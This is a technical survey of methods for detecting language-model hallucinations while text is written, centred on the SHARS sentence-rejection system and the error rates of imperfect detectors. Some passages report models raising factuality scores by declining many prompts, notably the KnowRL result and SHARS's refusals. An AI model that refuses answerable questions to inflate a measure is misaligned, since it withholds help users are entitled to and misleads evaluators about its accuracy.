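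Comparing claims with other complete answers partly suits a rejection loop, because the system can write those answers once, at the start, and check every later segment against them. About five answers are enough, since Bouchard and colleagues saw negligible gains beyond that. But a true detail scores low if the other answers leave it out, so the detector gives higher scores to what the model usually writes about a subject.

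An AUROC of 0.79 is far from perfect but still useful. When the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of supported claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

### Contradiction between two sentences

ChatProtect, a system from ETH Zurich described in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023), needs only one extra sample for each point it checks. If a model writes two conflicting sentences on the same point, at least one of them is false, and the system can establish that without an outside source.

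Getting the second sentence to address the same point is difficult. ChatProtect uses a small program to reduce the original sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and then leaves out the object. In a test article about William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT, ChatGPT had written that he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. ChatProtect gave ChatGPT the preceding text and asked for a sentence that completed "He; was born; _", and ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960. ChatProtect then asked a judging model, in this case also ChatGPT, to explain whether the two sentences conflicted before answering yes or no.

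Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were false. Neither sentence was true in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The system therefore has the judging model remove the conflicting information and keep the rest, instead of choosing between the sentences. Here the result was "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." After three rounds of revision, the system deletes any sentence that still produces a contradiction.

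Mündler and colleagues tested four models on descriptions of 30 subjects. The method drew out contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, detection had an F1 score of around 80%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that conflict, with recall, the share of conflicting pairs that the judge flags. On ChatGPT's own text, precision was 84.2% and recall 83.2%. Detection depended heavily on the judge, and Llama 2 70B had a precision of 95.3% but a recall of only 45.8%.

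These scores measure how well the judge recognises contradictions, not falsehoods. If ChatGPT had written 1955 both times, there would have been no contradiction to find and the error would have stayed. A model that is guessing also has fewer chances to contradict itself in one extra sentence than in ten samples.

Revision removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's text without reducing the number of contradiction-free sentences. Detection alone used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, mainly because each check repeats the preceding text.

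ChatProtect runs on a finished draft, but its check doesn't need one, because the prompts contain only the subject, the text before the sentence being checked and the sentence itself. A rejection loop could run the same check after each new sentence and either redraft the sentence or remove the conflicting part.

### Internal activations

At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers in each of its layers. These activations, also called hidden states, carry information that need not appear in the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract some of it. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the list h by a learned weight, adds everything up, and converts the total to a probability:

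p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe takes very little computation compared with running the model, and it needs no extra samples. But it needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use one on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. For each training question, they stored the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers, computed the entropy of those ten and labelled it high or low, which didn't require knowing the right answer. The trained probe can then estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, without sampling ten more. On short answers, it separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to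 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

They also checked that the probe's output depends on the information available to the model and not just on the type of question. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though it was trained only on questions without passages.

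An alternative is to train the probe on whether each answer was right. Researchers call this an accuracy probe or factuality probe, and Han and colleagues presented factuality probes for long answers at EMNLP 2025. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, the two kinds of probe did about equally well on familiar types of question. On new types, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. They still did worse than the sampling methods they approximate, and because they are trained to predict entropy, there is no particular reason to expect them to catch errors that a model repeats consistently.

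The entropy probes worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. This could allow early rejection, but in these tests the question had already fixed what the answer would be about. At the start of a new sentence in a biography, the topic may still be open. There is then no single fact to be uncertain about, and comparing drafts of the next sentence fails for the same reason.

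Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect hallucinated entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. A probe can score an entity as the model writes it because an entity has a definite place in the text, whereas a claim may only become clear at the end of the sentence. To build the labelled training set, the researchers had models answer thousands of prompts in fields such as biography, law and science. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

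The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

An annotated phrase is often longer than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token in the phrase to scoring only the most suspicious one, and in use an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The researchers also built a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B:

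| Detector | AUROC, general prompts | False entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 |

The training set contained no prompts from the medical test, so the probes had learned more than a list of subjects on which the model is weak. However, the same process produced the training and test labels. The probes could have scored higher by learning patterns specific to that process, an advantage unavailable to semantic entropy because it isn't trained. Unlike linear probes, adapters also change the text the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

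Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes also transferred between models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when applied to another model's answers. A company could therefore run an open model alongside a closed one and use the open model's activations to check the closed model's text, though everything would have to be processed twice.

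The main gap is false relations between real things. If a draft says Marwick taught at the University of Glasgow when she taught elsewhere, both names are real and only the link between them is wrong. The most damaging error in her biography, the word "architect", isn't a made-up name or date either. Obeso and colleagues noticed that their probes sometimes flagged broader phrases, such as an invented detail about where an event took place, but don't claim the probes do so reliably.

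Labelling entities one by one is expensive, and some newer detectors avoid it. The detector in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) also reads each token's activations but is trained with only one label per answer.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) measures how much the direction of the activations changes between neighbouring layers. It feeds this measurement to a small network, along with the activations themselves and the change since the last token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PoP had an AUROC of 0.755 with Llama 3 8B. Semantic entropy with five samples scored 0.741, and the better of two single-layer probes scored 0.661. PoP added 1.2% to the time per token, while semantic entropy made it five times as long.

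PoP's lead of 0.014 over semantic entropy could easily be chance, because Badu tested it on only about 120 questions, 15% of TruthfulQA's 817. The evidence is stronger for its speed and its advantage over a single-layer probe. On average, PoP's score crossed its warning threshold 1.2 tokens after an error began. Of the tokens it flagged, 71.8% belonged to false entities, and it flagged 68.4% of all the tokens in false entities.

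As of 2026, no single-pass detector is clearly the best. In tests by Li, Fang and colleagues, the ranking changed with the task and the model. Access to the model's activations raised the best achievable score but did not make good results reliable. The researchers labelled whole responses, so their ranking may not hold for single sentences.

### External evidence

All these methods depend on what the model has learned. If its training data gave the wrong year for Marwick's birth, it may repeat that year in every sample, never contradict itself and show no sign of uncertainty in its activations. A detector that looks up the year can still catch the error. It can also check events after training, and it is well suited to checking whether a summary follows a particular document.

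The usual procedure, which FActScore uses, is to split the text into claims, find passages relevant to each, and have a model judge whether they support it. Monitoring Decoding instead checks the text against a second language model, which can make the same mistakes as the first.

The labelling process that Obeso and colleagues built is one such detector, and its results give an idea of the accuracy to expect. Even with a strong model and web search, it missed about one in five planted errors and flagged about one in six correct entities. It also treated missing evidence as a sign of hallucination. That is reasonable for a famous person, but the web may have no page that confirms a true detail about an obscure botanist.

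Mündler and colleagues' annotators found nothing on Wikipedia or through web search that could settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions and 27.5% of GPT-4's. A search would have left those claims undecided, but the contradictions showed that something was wrong.

When the user supplies the document, finding evidence is easy, but locating the unsupported words is still difficult. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, gave models a source and a response and asked them to list every unsupported stretch of text. They scored the overlap with human annotations character by character:

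| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.0% | 71.2% | 42.2% |
| o3 | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after special training | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

GPT-5 found most of the unsupported text, but annotators had accepted 70% of what it flagged. These scores probably understate how useful GPT-5 and o3 would be in a loop that rejects sentences, because there the model only has to judge each sentence, not mark the exact characters that are unsupported. Both are OpenAI models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

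The special training rewarded the model for its F1 score on each response. At first, the model learned to flag too little, because it could earn the full reward on an error-free response by listing nothing but had to find exactly the right words when there were errors. Su and colleagues corrected this by halving the weight of the error-free examples, which raised their 7-billion-parameter model's recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered its precision by two points.

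Retrieving passages before writing removed only some of the contradictions that ChatProtect detects. Mündler and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions with and without retrieved passages, and the passages lowered the share of answers with a detected contradiction from 18.2% to 12.7%. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the crucial fact.

### Judging text that is still being written

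For a rejection loop, a detector has to work without the rest of the answer. Most of these can, but they differ in whether they also need the rest of the sentence:

| Detector | What it needs | When it can first judge | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity probe or PoP | Activations and labelled training text | While the model is writing the sentence | False links between real things |
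| Semantic entropy | Several answers to questions about each claim | When the claim is complete | Errors the model repeats consistently |
| Comparison with other answers | Five to ten complete answers, written first | When the claim is complete | Errors the model repeats consistently |
| ChatProtect | A second sentence and a judging model | When the sentence is complete | Errors the model repeats consistently |
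| Search or documents | A source that covers the claim | When the claim is complete | Errors the source shares or doesn't cover |

Researchers usually test probes on finished answers, but for a linear probe the results should also hold for unfinished ones. In the usual kind of language model, the activations at one token depend only on that token and the text before it, so the probe gives a name the same score whether the answer stops there or continues. With a detector that reads the whole answer at once, later sentences can change the scores of earlier ones.

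A loop that uses a score designed for whole answers should apply it to each segment separately, because an average over the whole text can hide a false sentence. PoP's overall score, for example, starts from the average of its token scores. If an answer has 200 sound tokens with a score of 0.1, followed by a false sentence of 20 tokens with a score of 0.8, the average is 0.16 over the whole text but 0.8 over the false sentence.

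Checking a sentence before it ends can lead to rejecting a true one. Suppose the model is writing "Marwick designed the Dundee library, according to a newspaper that had confused her with her cousin." The sentence may be true, but its first five words look like a plain falsehood. A detector that stops the model at "library" rejects the sentence before the model has written the correction. A claim checker that runs at the full stop can accept it, and waiting until then requires only a few extra tokens.

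## SHARS, a system that rejects false sentences as they are written

SHARS (Segment-wise HAllucination Rejection Sampling) runs a hallucination detector on each sentence before the model writes the next. Li and colleagues developed it at OATML, a machine-learning group in Oxford's computer science department. Its detector, HalluSE, looks for disagreement among the model's own answers, as semantic entropy does. The design details and figures attributed here to Li and colleagues come from a machine-written summary of their paper on the website Paper Notes. The summary contains at least one apparent copying error.

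### One sentence, from draft to decision

Suppose the model opens its biography of Edda Marwick, the invented botanist, with "Edda Marwick was a Scottish architect who died in 2004." SHARS splits the sentence into claims and pairs each claim with the person or thing it describes. It then has the model answer several questions about each claim, repeating each question several times, and averages the semantic entropy of the answers. HalluSE treats a claim as hallucinated if its average exceeds a threshold θ.

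The made-up figures below use two questions per claim and a θ of 0.6. Each question has four sampled answers, and the draft's own claim counts as a fifth, as in the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues.

| Claim about Edda Marwick | Answers to one question | Answers to another question | Average entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was Scottish | Scottish (5) | Scottish (5) | 0 | passes |
| was an architect | architect (2), botanist (2), painter (1) | architect (2), botanist (3) | 0.86 | fails |
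| died in 2004 | 2004 (5) | 2004 (4), 2005 (1) | 0.25 | passes |

SHARS keeps a sentence if all its claims pass and discards it if they all fail. Some claims in this sentence failed, so the model rewrites it using only the ones that passed, and the answer now begins "Edda Marwick was Scottish and died in 2004."

Li and colleagues tried two ways of rewriting. They either showed the model the original sentence with the doubtful parts marked and asked it to delete them, or gave it a list of the claims that passed and asked for a sentence containing them. The list worked better on small and medium-sized models, perhaps because it leaves nothing false in the prompt for the model to copy.

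The rewritten sentence no longer contains the error, but it doesn't give Marwick's real profession either. SHARS removes statements the model is unsure about, including some that are true. If the model later drafts "She was a botanist", its answers will be just as mixed, so HalluSE will probably reject that true claim too.

### How HalluSE differs from plain semantic entropy

Plain semantic entropy treats any disagreement between answers as uncertainty. But in long text, answers can also disagree because the question was unclear or has several right answers. HalluSE makes three changes to reduce these false alarms.

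Pairing each claim with its subject prevents confusion about who or what the claim describes. Take the sentence "Marwick studied under John Orr, who was born in 1898." If a splitter extracts only "was born in 1898," the resulting question may be "When was she born?" The model correctly answers 1931, Marwick's birth year, which conflicts with the draft even though both dates are right. The pair (John Orr, was born in 1898) leads to a question about Orr.

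HalluSE also uses a prompt designed to produce questions with one clear kind of answer. For example, "Where did Marwick work?" could get the answers "Glasgow", "a university" and "Scotland", which are compatible but differ in meaning. "At which university did Marwick teach?" allows less variation.

Some clear questions, such as the one about Katherine Ryan's profession, have several true answers. If the model's five answers are comedian, comedian, writer, actor and singer, the entropy is 1.33, which looks like serious doubt. HalluSE therefore tells the model to give all valid answers each time. If it gives the same full list five times, the entropy is 0. But if the lists differ, as with "comedian and actor" and "comedian, writer and actor", they would still fall into different groups, because the strict rule groups two answers only if each implies the other.

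Li and colleagues compared HalluSE with other detectors using Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They tested the detectors on FactualBio, the set of 150 labelled claims from the original work on semantic entropy. The last column, AURAC, is the accuracy of the claims that remain after a detector removes the most doubtful ones, averaged over every possible cutoff.

| Detector | AUROC | AURAC |
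|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.576 | 69.3% |
| Asking again after showing it several of its own answers | 0.698 | 73.3% |
| Plain semantic entropy | 0.662 | 73.1% |
| HalluSE | 0.729 | 77.3% |

The changes raised the AUROC by 0.067 over plain semantic entropy. With only 150 claims, the smaller lead of 0.031 over the second method in the table could easily be due to chance. Plain semantic entropy also did worse here than in the original study, where it beat both questioning methods. A possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the FactualBio biographies, so Qwen3-32B was presumably checking another model's claims, whereas in SHARS it checks its own.

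### The next draft after a rejection

SHARS uses a strategy Li and colleagues call Following to make the model less likely to repeat a rejected sentence. It temporarily leaves the rejected sentence in place and has the model continue writing after it.

Suppose SHARS rejects "Her best-known building is the public library in Dundee." The sentence stays in the model's context while it writes the next one. Because the model ordinarily tends to move through a subject without repeating itself, it is unlikely to write the same sentence again and may turn to something else, such as Marwick's last years. If the new sentence passes, SHARS adds it to the answer and leaves out the rejected one.

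Li and colleagues keep rejected text out of HalluSE's entropy calculation. If the rejected sentence were in the model's context when it answered a question about Marwick's best-known building, it might answer "the Dundee library" every time, and the entropy would fall to zero.

The rejected sentence stays in the writing model's context, which conflicts with the reason for rejecting early, that one false claim can lead to others. A model that has just written that Marwick was an architect may go on to discuss her buildings. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this tendency in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the largest of them, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The link remained when the comparison covered only answers containing both kinds of claim, which reduces the effect of some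 topics being harder than others.

Semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Hiding rejected text from HalluSE may prevent some of this drop. But if HalluSE wrongly accepts a false sentence, that sentence stays in the answer, and the errors that follow from it may be harder to detect.

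Deleting a sentence can also break the connection between its neighbours. After the sentence about the library, the model might write "It opened in 1968." The date could be correct and pass the check, but once the library sentence is gone, the reader can't tell what "it" refers to.

SHARS stops writing when the model signals that the answer is complete, when the text reaches a length limit, or when a set number of consecutive drafts fail completely. If those failures come at the very beginning, the user gets no answer. If they come later, the answer ends with the sentences that passed. With a limit of five, if 60% of drafts on a subject fail completely, the chance that the next five all fail is about 8%. If 90% fail, the chance is 59%. The rule therefore tends to stop the model on subjects where it is unreliable, without a separate test for this. Raising θ lets more claims pass and makes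 stopping less likely.

### Results on biographies

The main test used FActScore's biography prompts, with no limit on length. Li and colleagues ran SHARS on Qwen3-32B in two settings. SHARS-Info favours fuller answers, and SHARS-Prec favours precision.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
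| DoLa | 95.6% | unclear | unclear | 53.1% |
| ChatProtect | 98.9% | unclear | unclear | 54.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS-Info | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS-Prec | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

The unclear entries seem to come from a copying error in the summary. It lists 8.2 supported and 9.3 unsupported claims for DoLa, which would make DoLa's precision 46.9%, but swapping the two counts gives the stated 53.1%. Swapping ChatProtect's counts also gives its stated precision.

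The strongest competing method is Self-Endorse, from *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024). It samples several complete answers, splits them into factual claims, and scores each claim by the share of the other answers that support it. It either picks the answer with the best average score or has the model write a new one from the best-supported claims. With ten samples, writing a new answer raised precision from 53.2% to 67.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 63.1% to 73.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The total number of claims, true and false, fell by about two in each case.

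In the comparison with SHARS, Self-Endorse was 10.8 points more precise than greedy decoding, close to the 10-point gain that Wang and colleagues found for their larger model. But it produced 1.3 fewer supported claims per answer than greedy decoding, whereas in Wang and colleagues' test the number of supported facts rose slightly, from about 12.6 to 13.4. SHARS-Info was more precise than Self-Endorse, produced more supported claims per answer, and answered slightly more prompts.

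FActScore leaves out refusals, so a system can raise its score by declining the hardest prompts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found this effect in KnowRL, a method that trains models to be more accurate. The released KnowRL model declined most questions in a short-answer test, and its score rose because the measure excluded the questions it declined.

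Refusals can explain only part of the SHARS gain. Even if every greedy answer to a prompt that SHARS declined were completely false, removing those answers would raise greedy decoding's average precision from 52.4% to only about 56% on the prompts SHARS-Info answered, and to about 63% on those SHARS-Prec answered. SHARS-Info reached 73.5% and SHARS-Prec 78.4%. The real effect of refusals is probably smaller, since few answers are completely false.

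Refusals matter more when counting how much a user learns. If the claim counts in the table cover only answered prompts, 100 prompts produce roughly:

| Method | Supported claims from 100 prompts | Unsupported claims from 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 965 | 876 |
| SHARS-Info | 1,087 | 390 |
| SHARS-Prec | 915 | 255 |

SHARS-Info thus provides more true claims than greedy decoding and fewer than half as many false ones. SHARS-Prec removes still more false claims but provides slightly fewer true claims than greedy decoding, because it declines to answer more than one prompt in six.

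The rise in supported claims per answer is evidence that SHARS does more than filter, since running HalluSE over a finished answer could remove false claims but not add true ones. Li and colleagues argue that an open question has far more true answers than a model normally gives, and that rejecting doubtful sentences leads the model to generate others. SHARS may also produce more supported claims because it writes for longer. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from preventing snowballing, because removing isolated errors and adding new true sentences would also raise precision.

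SHARS also worked with a cruder detector. When Li and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with token-based entropy, which ignores meaning, precision was 70.1%, still above Self-Endorse. So the rewriting and stopping loop itself probably accounts for much of the gain, though a fair comparison would also need that version's response rate. On Qwen3-4B, a model one-eighth the size, SHARS raised precision by 16 to 24 points.

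### Rewriting and redrafting compared

Li and colleagues also tested the system without rewriting and without the Following strategy. The alternative to Following, called the Temperature strategy, presumably redrafts from the same position with more randomness. The full system in this test matches neither SHARS-Info nor SHARS-Prec, so this test's figures are best compared with each other.

| Redrafting strategy | Rewrites mixed sentences | Prompts answered | Factual precision |
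|---|---|---|---|
| Following | yes | 91.8% | 69.4% |
| Temperature | yes | 95.6% | 64.8% |
| Following | no | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| Temperature | no | 40.1% | 76.2% |

Without rewriting, SHARS discards any sentence that contains a doubtful claim, and with the Following strategy it answers only 54.4% of prompts. A simple calculation shows why the drop is large. Suppose each sentence contains four claims, each true with probability 0.7 independently of the others, and the detector makes no mistakes. Then 24% of sentences are entirely true, fewer than 1% are entirely false, and 75% are mixed. Almost every draft contributes something if SHARS can rewrite it, but 76% of drafts fail if it can't, which leaves a 25% chance that the first five all fail and the user gets no answer.

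Precision was higher without rewriting, but the versions without it also answered far fewer prompts, probably those about people the model knew best. Comparing all four versions on the same prompts would show whether rewriting adds errors or whether the difference comes from which prompts were answered.

With rewriting, the Following strategy was 4.6 points more precise than the Temperature strategy but answered fewer prompts. Without rewriting, it was 2.7 points less precise but answered more prompts. Following therefore seems useful for precision in the complete system.

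### Combining SHARS with training

SHARS does not change the model, so it can also run on a model already trained to be more accurate. Li and colleagues tested it with *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024), a training method that scores whole answers and individual sentences, treating each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the text before it. SHARS also judges text sentence by sentence, but it does so while the model writes instead of during training.

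Adding SHARS raised the precision of the FactAlign model from 53.1% to 80.6%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that training and rejection complement each other. The increase shows that SHARS can improve a model trained this way, but showing that the training also helps would require comparing SHARS on the FactAlign model with SHARS on the same model before that training.

There is some reason to doubt that FactAlign adds much. Amatya and colleagues found that the released FactAlign model scored 2.68 points above its starting model on a measure combining precision with the number of supported claims. Their own version, trained from the small model Gemma 2B, scored 2.64 points below its baseline, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of 24.8. They had left out a set of general prompts, and the original researchers had also found no gain without those prompts. Amatya and colleagues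 then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five methods, including FactAlign. None of the resulting models was reliably better than the starting model across the four tests.

### What remains to be tested

The reported gains are large, but the factuality tests were all in English. HalluSE has to split sentences, write clear questions and recognise answers with the same meaning, and a model may be worse at each of these in a language with less training data.

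Web search and knowledge bases could supply facts the model has never learned, but Li and colleagues leave them for future work. Search could also interfere with HalluSE. If a retrieved page gives the wrong year for Marwick's death and the model reads it before answering, all its answers may agree on that year, which would make the entropy zero.

The largest model in these results has 32 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how the gains would change with size. Chakrabarti estimates that Qwen3-32B's share of unsupported claims more than triples over a FActScore biography, from 13.8% to about 45%. The relative increase is much smaller for Qwen3-4B, from 66.5% to about 92%. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models deteriorate faster as they write, but the increases in percentage points show no steady trend. They are 26, 27, 20 and 32 for the models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.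 Larger models start with far fewer errors, so SHARS may have less to remove at the beginning of an answer.

HalluSE's repeated sampling would also take a lot of compute with a very large model. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible replacement, a probe that uses the model's activations from a single answer. The paper reports that the probe performs about as well as methods that need many samples. Han, Band and colleagues tested detectors on open models with up to 405 billion parameters, but a probe that does well on finished answers might behave differently when its output determines what the model writes next.

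Scores for the same model can also differ widely between studies. Chakrabarti found that 65.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims on FActScore were supported, while the SHARS tests found 52.4% with greedy decoding. Amatya and colleagues found that the evidence source, the judge model and the target number of claims each changed results more than any of the five training methods did. Comparing SHARS with greedy decoding within one study is therefore more informative than the exact figure of 73.5% or 78.4%.

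Human readers might notice problems that factual precision doesn't measure. FActScore and similar measures count a true claim even if it has little to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. SHARS could have the same problem, because a model whose sentences keep being rejected may turn to safe but marginal facts. A biography of Marwick could gain several supported claims by describing Leith, where she was born, while never mentioning that she was a botanist. Asking readers to compare SHARS answers with ordinary ones for relevance, completeness and flow would show how often this happens.

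## What a fallible detector lets through

Every detector sometimes misses a false segment, which then stays in the answer, and sometimes flags a sound one, which is then discarded. How much of the finished answer is false depends on how often each error happens and how often the model drafts something false.

### The error rate of accepted text

Let h be the hallucination rate, or the share of drafts that are false. The miss rate m is the share of false drafts that the detector accepts, and the false alarm rate f is the share of sound drafts that it rejects. False drafts that pass then make up hm of all drafts, and sound drafts that pass make up (1 − h)(1 − f). The loop keeps drafting until something passes, so the share of accepted segments that are false is

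error rate = hm ÷ (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

The bottom of the fraction is the acceptance rate Z, so a segment takes 1/Z drafts on average.

Suppose a detector misses 20% of false drafts and rejects 20% of correct ones. The model might get 40% of its drafts wrong on a fairly familiar subject and 90% wrong on an obscure one, such as a little-known botanist.

| | Familiar subject (h = 0.4) | Obscure subject (h = 0.9) |
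|---|---|---|
| False drafts that pass, out of 100 | 8 | 18 |
| Sound drafts that pass, out of 100 | 48 | 8 |
| Share of accepted segments that are false | 14% | 69% |
| Drafts per accepted segment | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The detector multiplies the ratio of false to sound segments by m ÷ (1 − f), which is one quarter here. On the familiar subject, the ratio falls from 2:3 to 1:6. On the obscure subject, it falls from 9:1 to 9:4, which still leaves more false segments than sound ones. Reducing the share of false segments on the obscure subject to 14%, the same as on the familiar one, would require a miss rate of 1.5% at the same false alarm rate. The method is therefore weakest on the subjects where a user most needs it, and it takes twice as many drafts on the obscure subject as on the familiar one.

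A model's hallucination rate can vary a lot between subjects. Chakrabarti found support for 75.2% of Qwen3-32B's claims on LongFact++, a set of prompts for long answers, but for only 37.1% on WildHallucinations, whose subjects come from real conversations with chatbots. If the same detector were applied claim by claim, about 8% of the claims it accepted would be false on LongFact++ and about 30% on WildHallucinations.

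Even a 14% chance that an accepted sentence is false adds up over a long answer. If ten accepted sentences each have that chance independently, the chance that all ten are true is 21%.

### What extra retries do

A larger retry budget makes it more likely that some draft will pass. It doesn't change the mix of drafts that pass, as long as the model samples each one from the same probabilities. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of getting a sound segment from at most N drafts:

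P(sound segment) = (A ÷ Z) × (1 − (1 − Z)^N)

Here A is the chance that a draft is sound and passes. The second factor grows with every retry, but the first never changes. On the obscure subject, the results are:

| Retry budget | Sound segment accepted | False segment accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draft | 8% | 18% | 74% |
| 5 drafts | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| 10 drafts | 29% | 66% | 5% |
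| No limit | 31% | 69% | 0% |

In every row, 69% of what the loop accepts is false.

Retries can raise the share of false text over a whole answer. If an answer has 100 sentences, half on the familiar subject and half on the obscure one, and each gets one draft, 41 pass and 13 of those (32%) are false. With unlimited drafts, all 100 pass and 42 are false. The extra drafts go mostly to the obscure subject because the detector rejects more drafts there.

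Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in code. They had models write up to 1,000 solutions to each of a set of small programming tasks. They used the tests supplied with the tasks as the detector, and a much larger set of tests to check which of the passing solutions were correct. They call a wrong solution that passes a false positive, which is a miss in the terms used here. The rate of false positives rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the later attempts went to the hard ones. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

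They then counted each correct solution as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. In the two worked cases, an answer likewise becomes worse than nothing if false sentences do enough harm. The threshold is six times the good that a true sentence does on the familiar subject, and 0.44 times on the obscure one.

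Retries also can't make a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o's first attempt even with unlimited tries. In the obscure case above, a model with no detector that got 60% of its drafts wrong would still beat the filtered model.

A stronger model's errors can be harder to detect, though. On one of the same sets of tasks, Iyengar found that only 1.5% of wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This fits with the earlier result because a strong model writes far fewer wrong solutions. If the weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the strong one 15%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong one's. But the tests' miss rate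 is about twenty times higher for the strong model, so a miss rate measured on one model is of little use for predicting the rate on another.

Both studies deal with code, where tests either pass or fail. The formulas hold for any detector, but the figures for prose could be quite different.

### Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

Semantic entropy, HalluSE and similar detectors use no outside evidence. A loop that relies on them works only if three conditions hold, and each holds only some of the time. The model must be able to write a true alternative after a rejection, its false statements must be less stable than its true ones when it answers again, and the detector must be able to measure that instability.

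An average success rate can hide the cases where the model has no true alternative. Llama 3 8B solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Factual writing can partly avoid this problem, since a model writing a biography can move on to another fact about the person. That doesn't help when the user asked for one particular fact or when the model has no information about the person.

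A model's most frequent answer may be wrong even when the model can produce the correct one. Given enough attempts, Llama 3 8B answers 98% of the MATH problems correctly at least once, but its most frequent answer is correct for only about 43% of them. So for roughly half the problems, the model can find the right answer but gives some wrong answer more often.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which every sample repeats the error. They called a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely,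 so some of these errors might have varied at a higher temperature. Still, if the varying errors disappear first, a detector that relies on variation will miss a growing share of those that remain.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a form of this specific to long answers. A model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. When it writes the biography again, it makes the same mistake and invents a similar life, so the biographies agree but are all false. The model gives different answers each time it is asked for the person's profession in a new session, but the long answers hide this instability.

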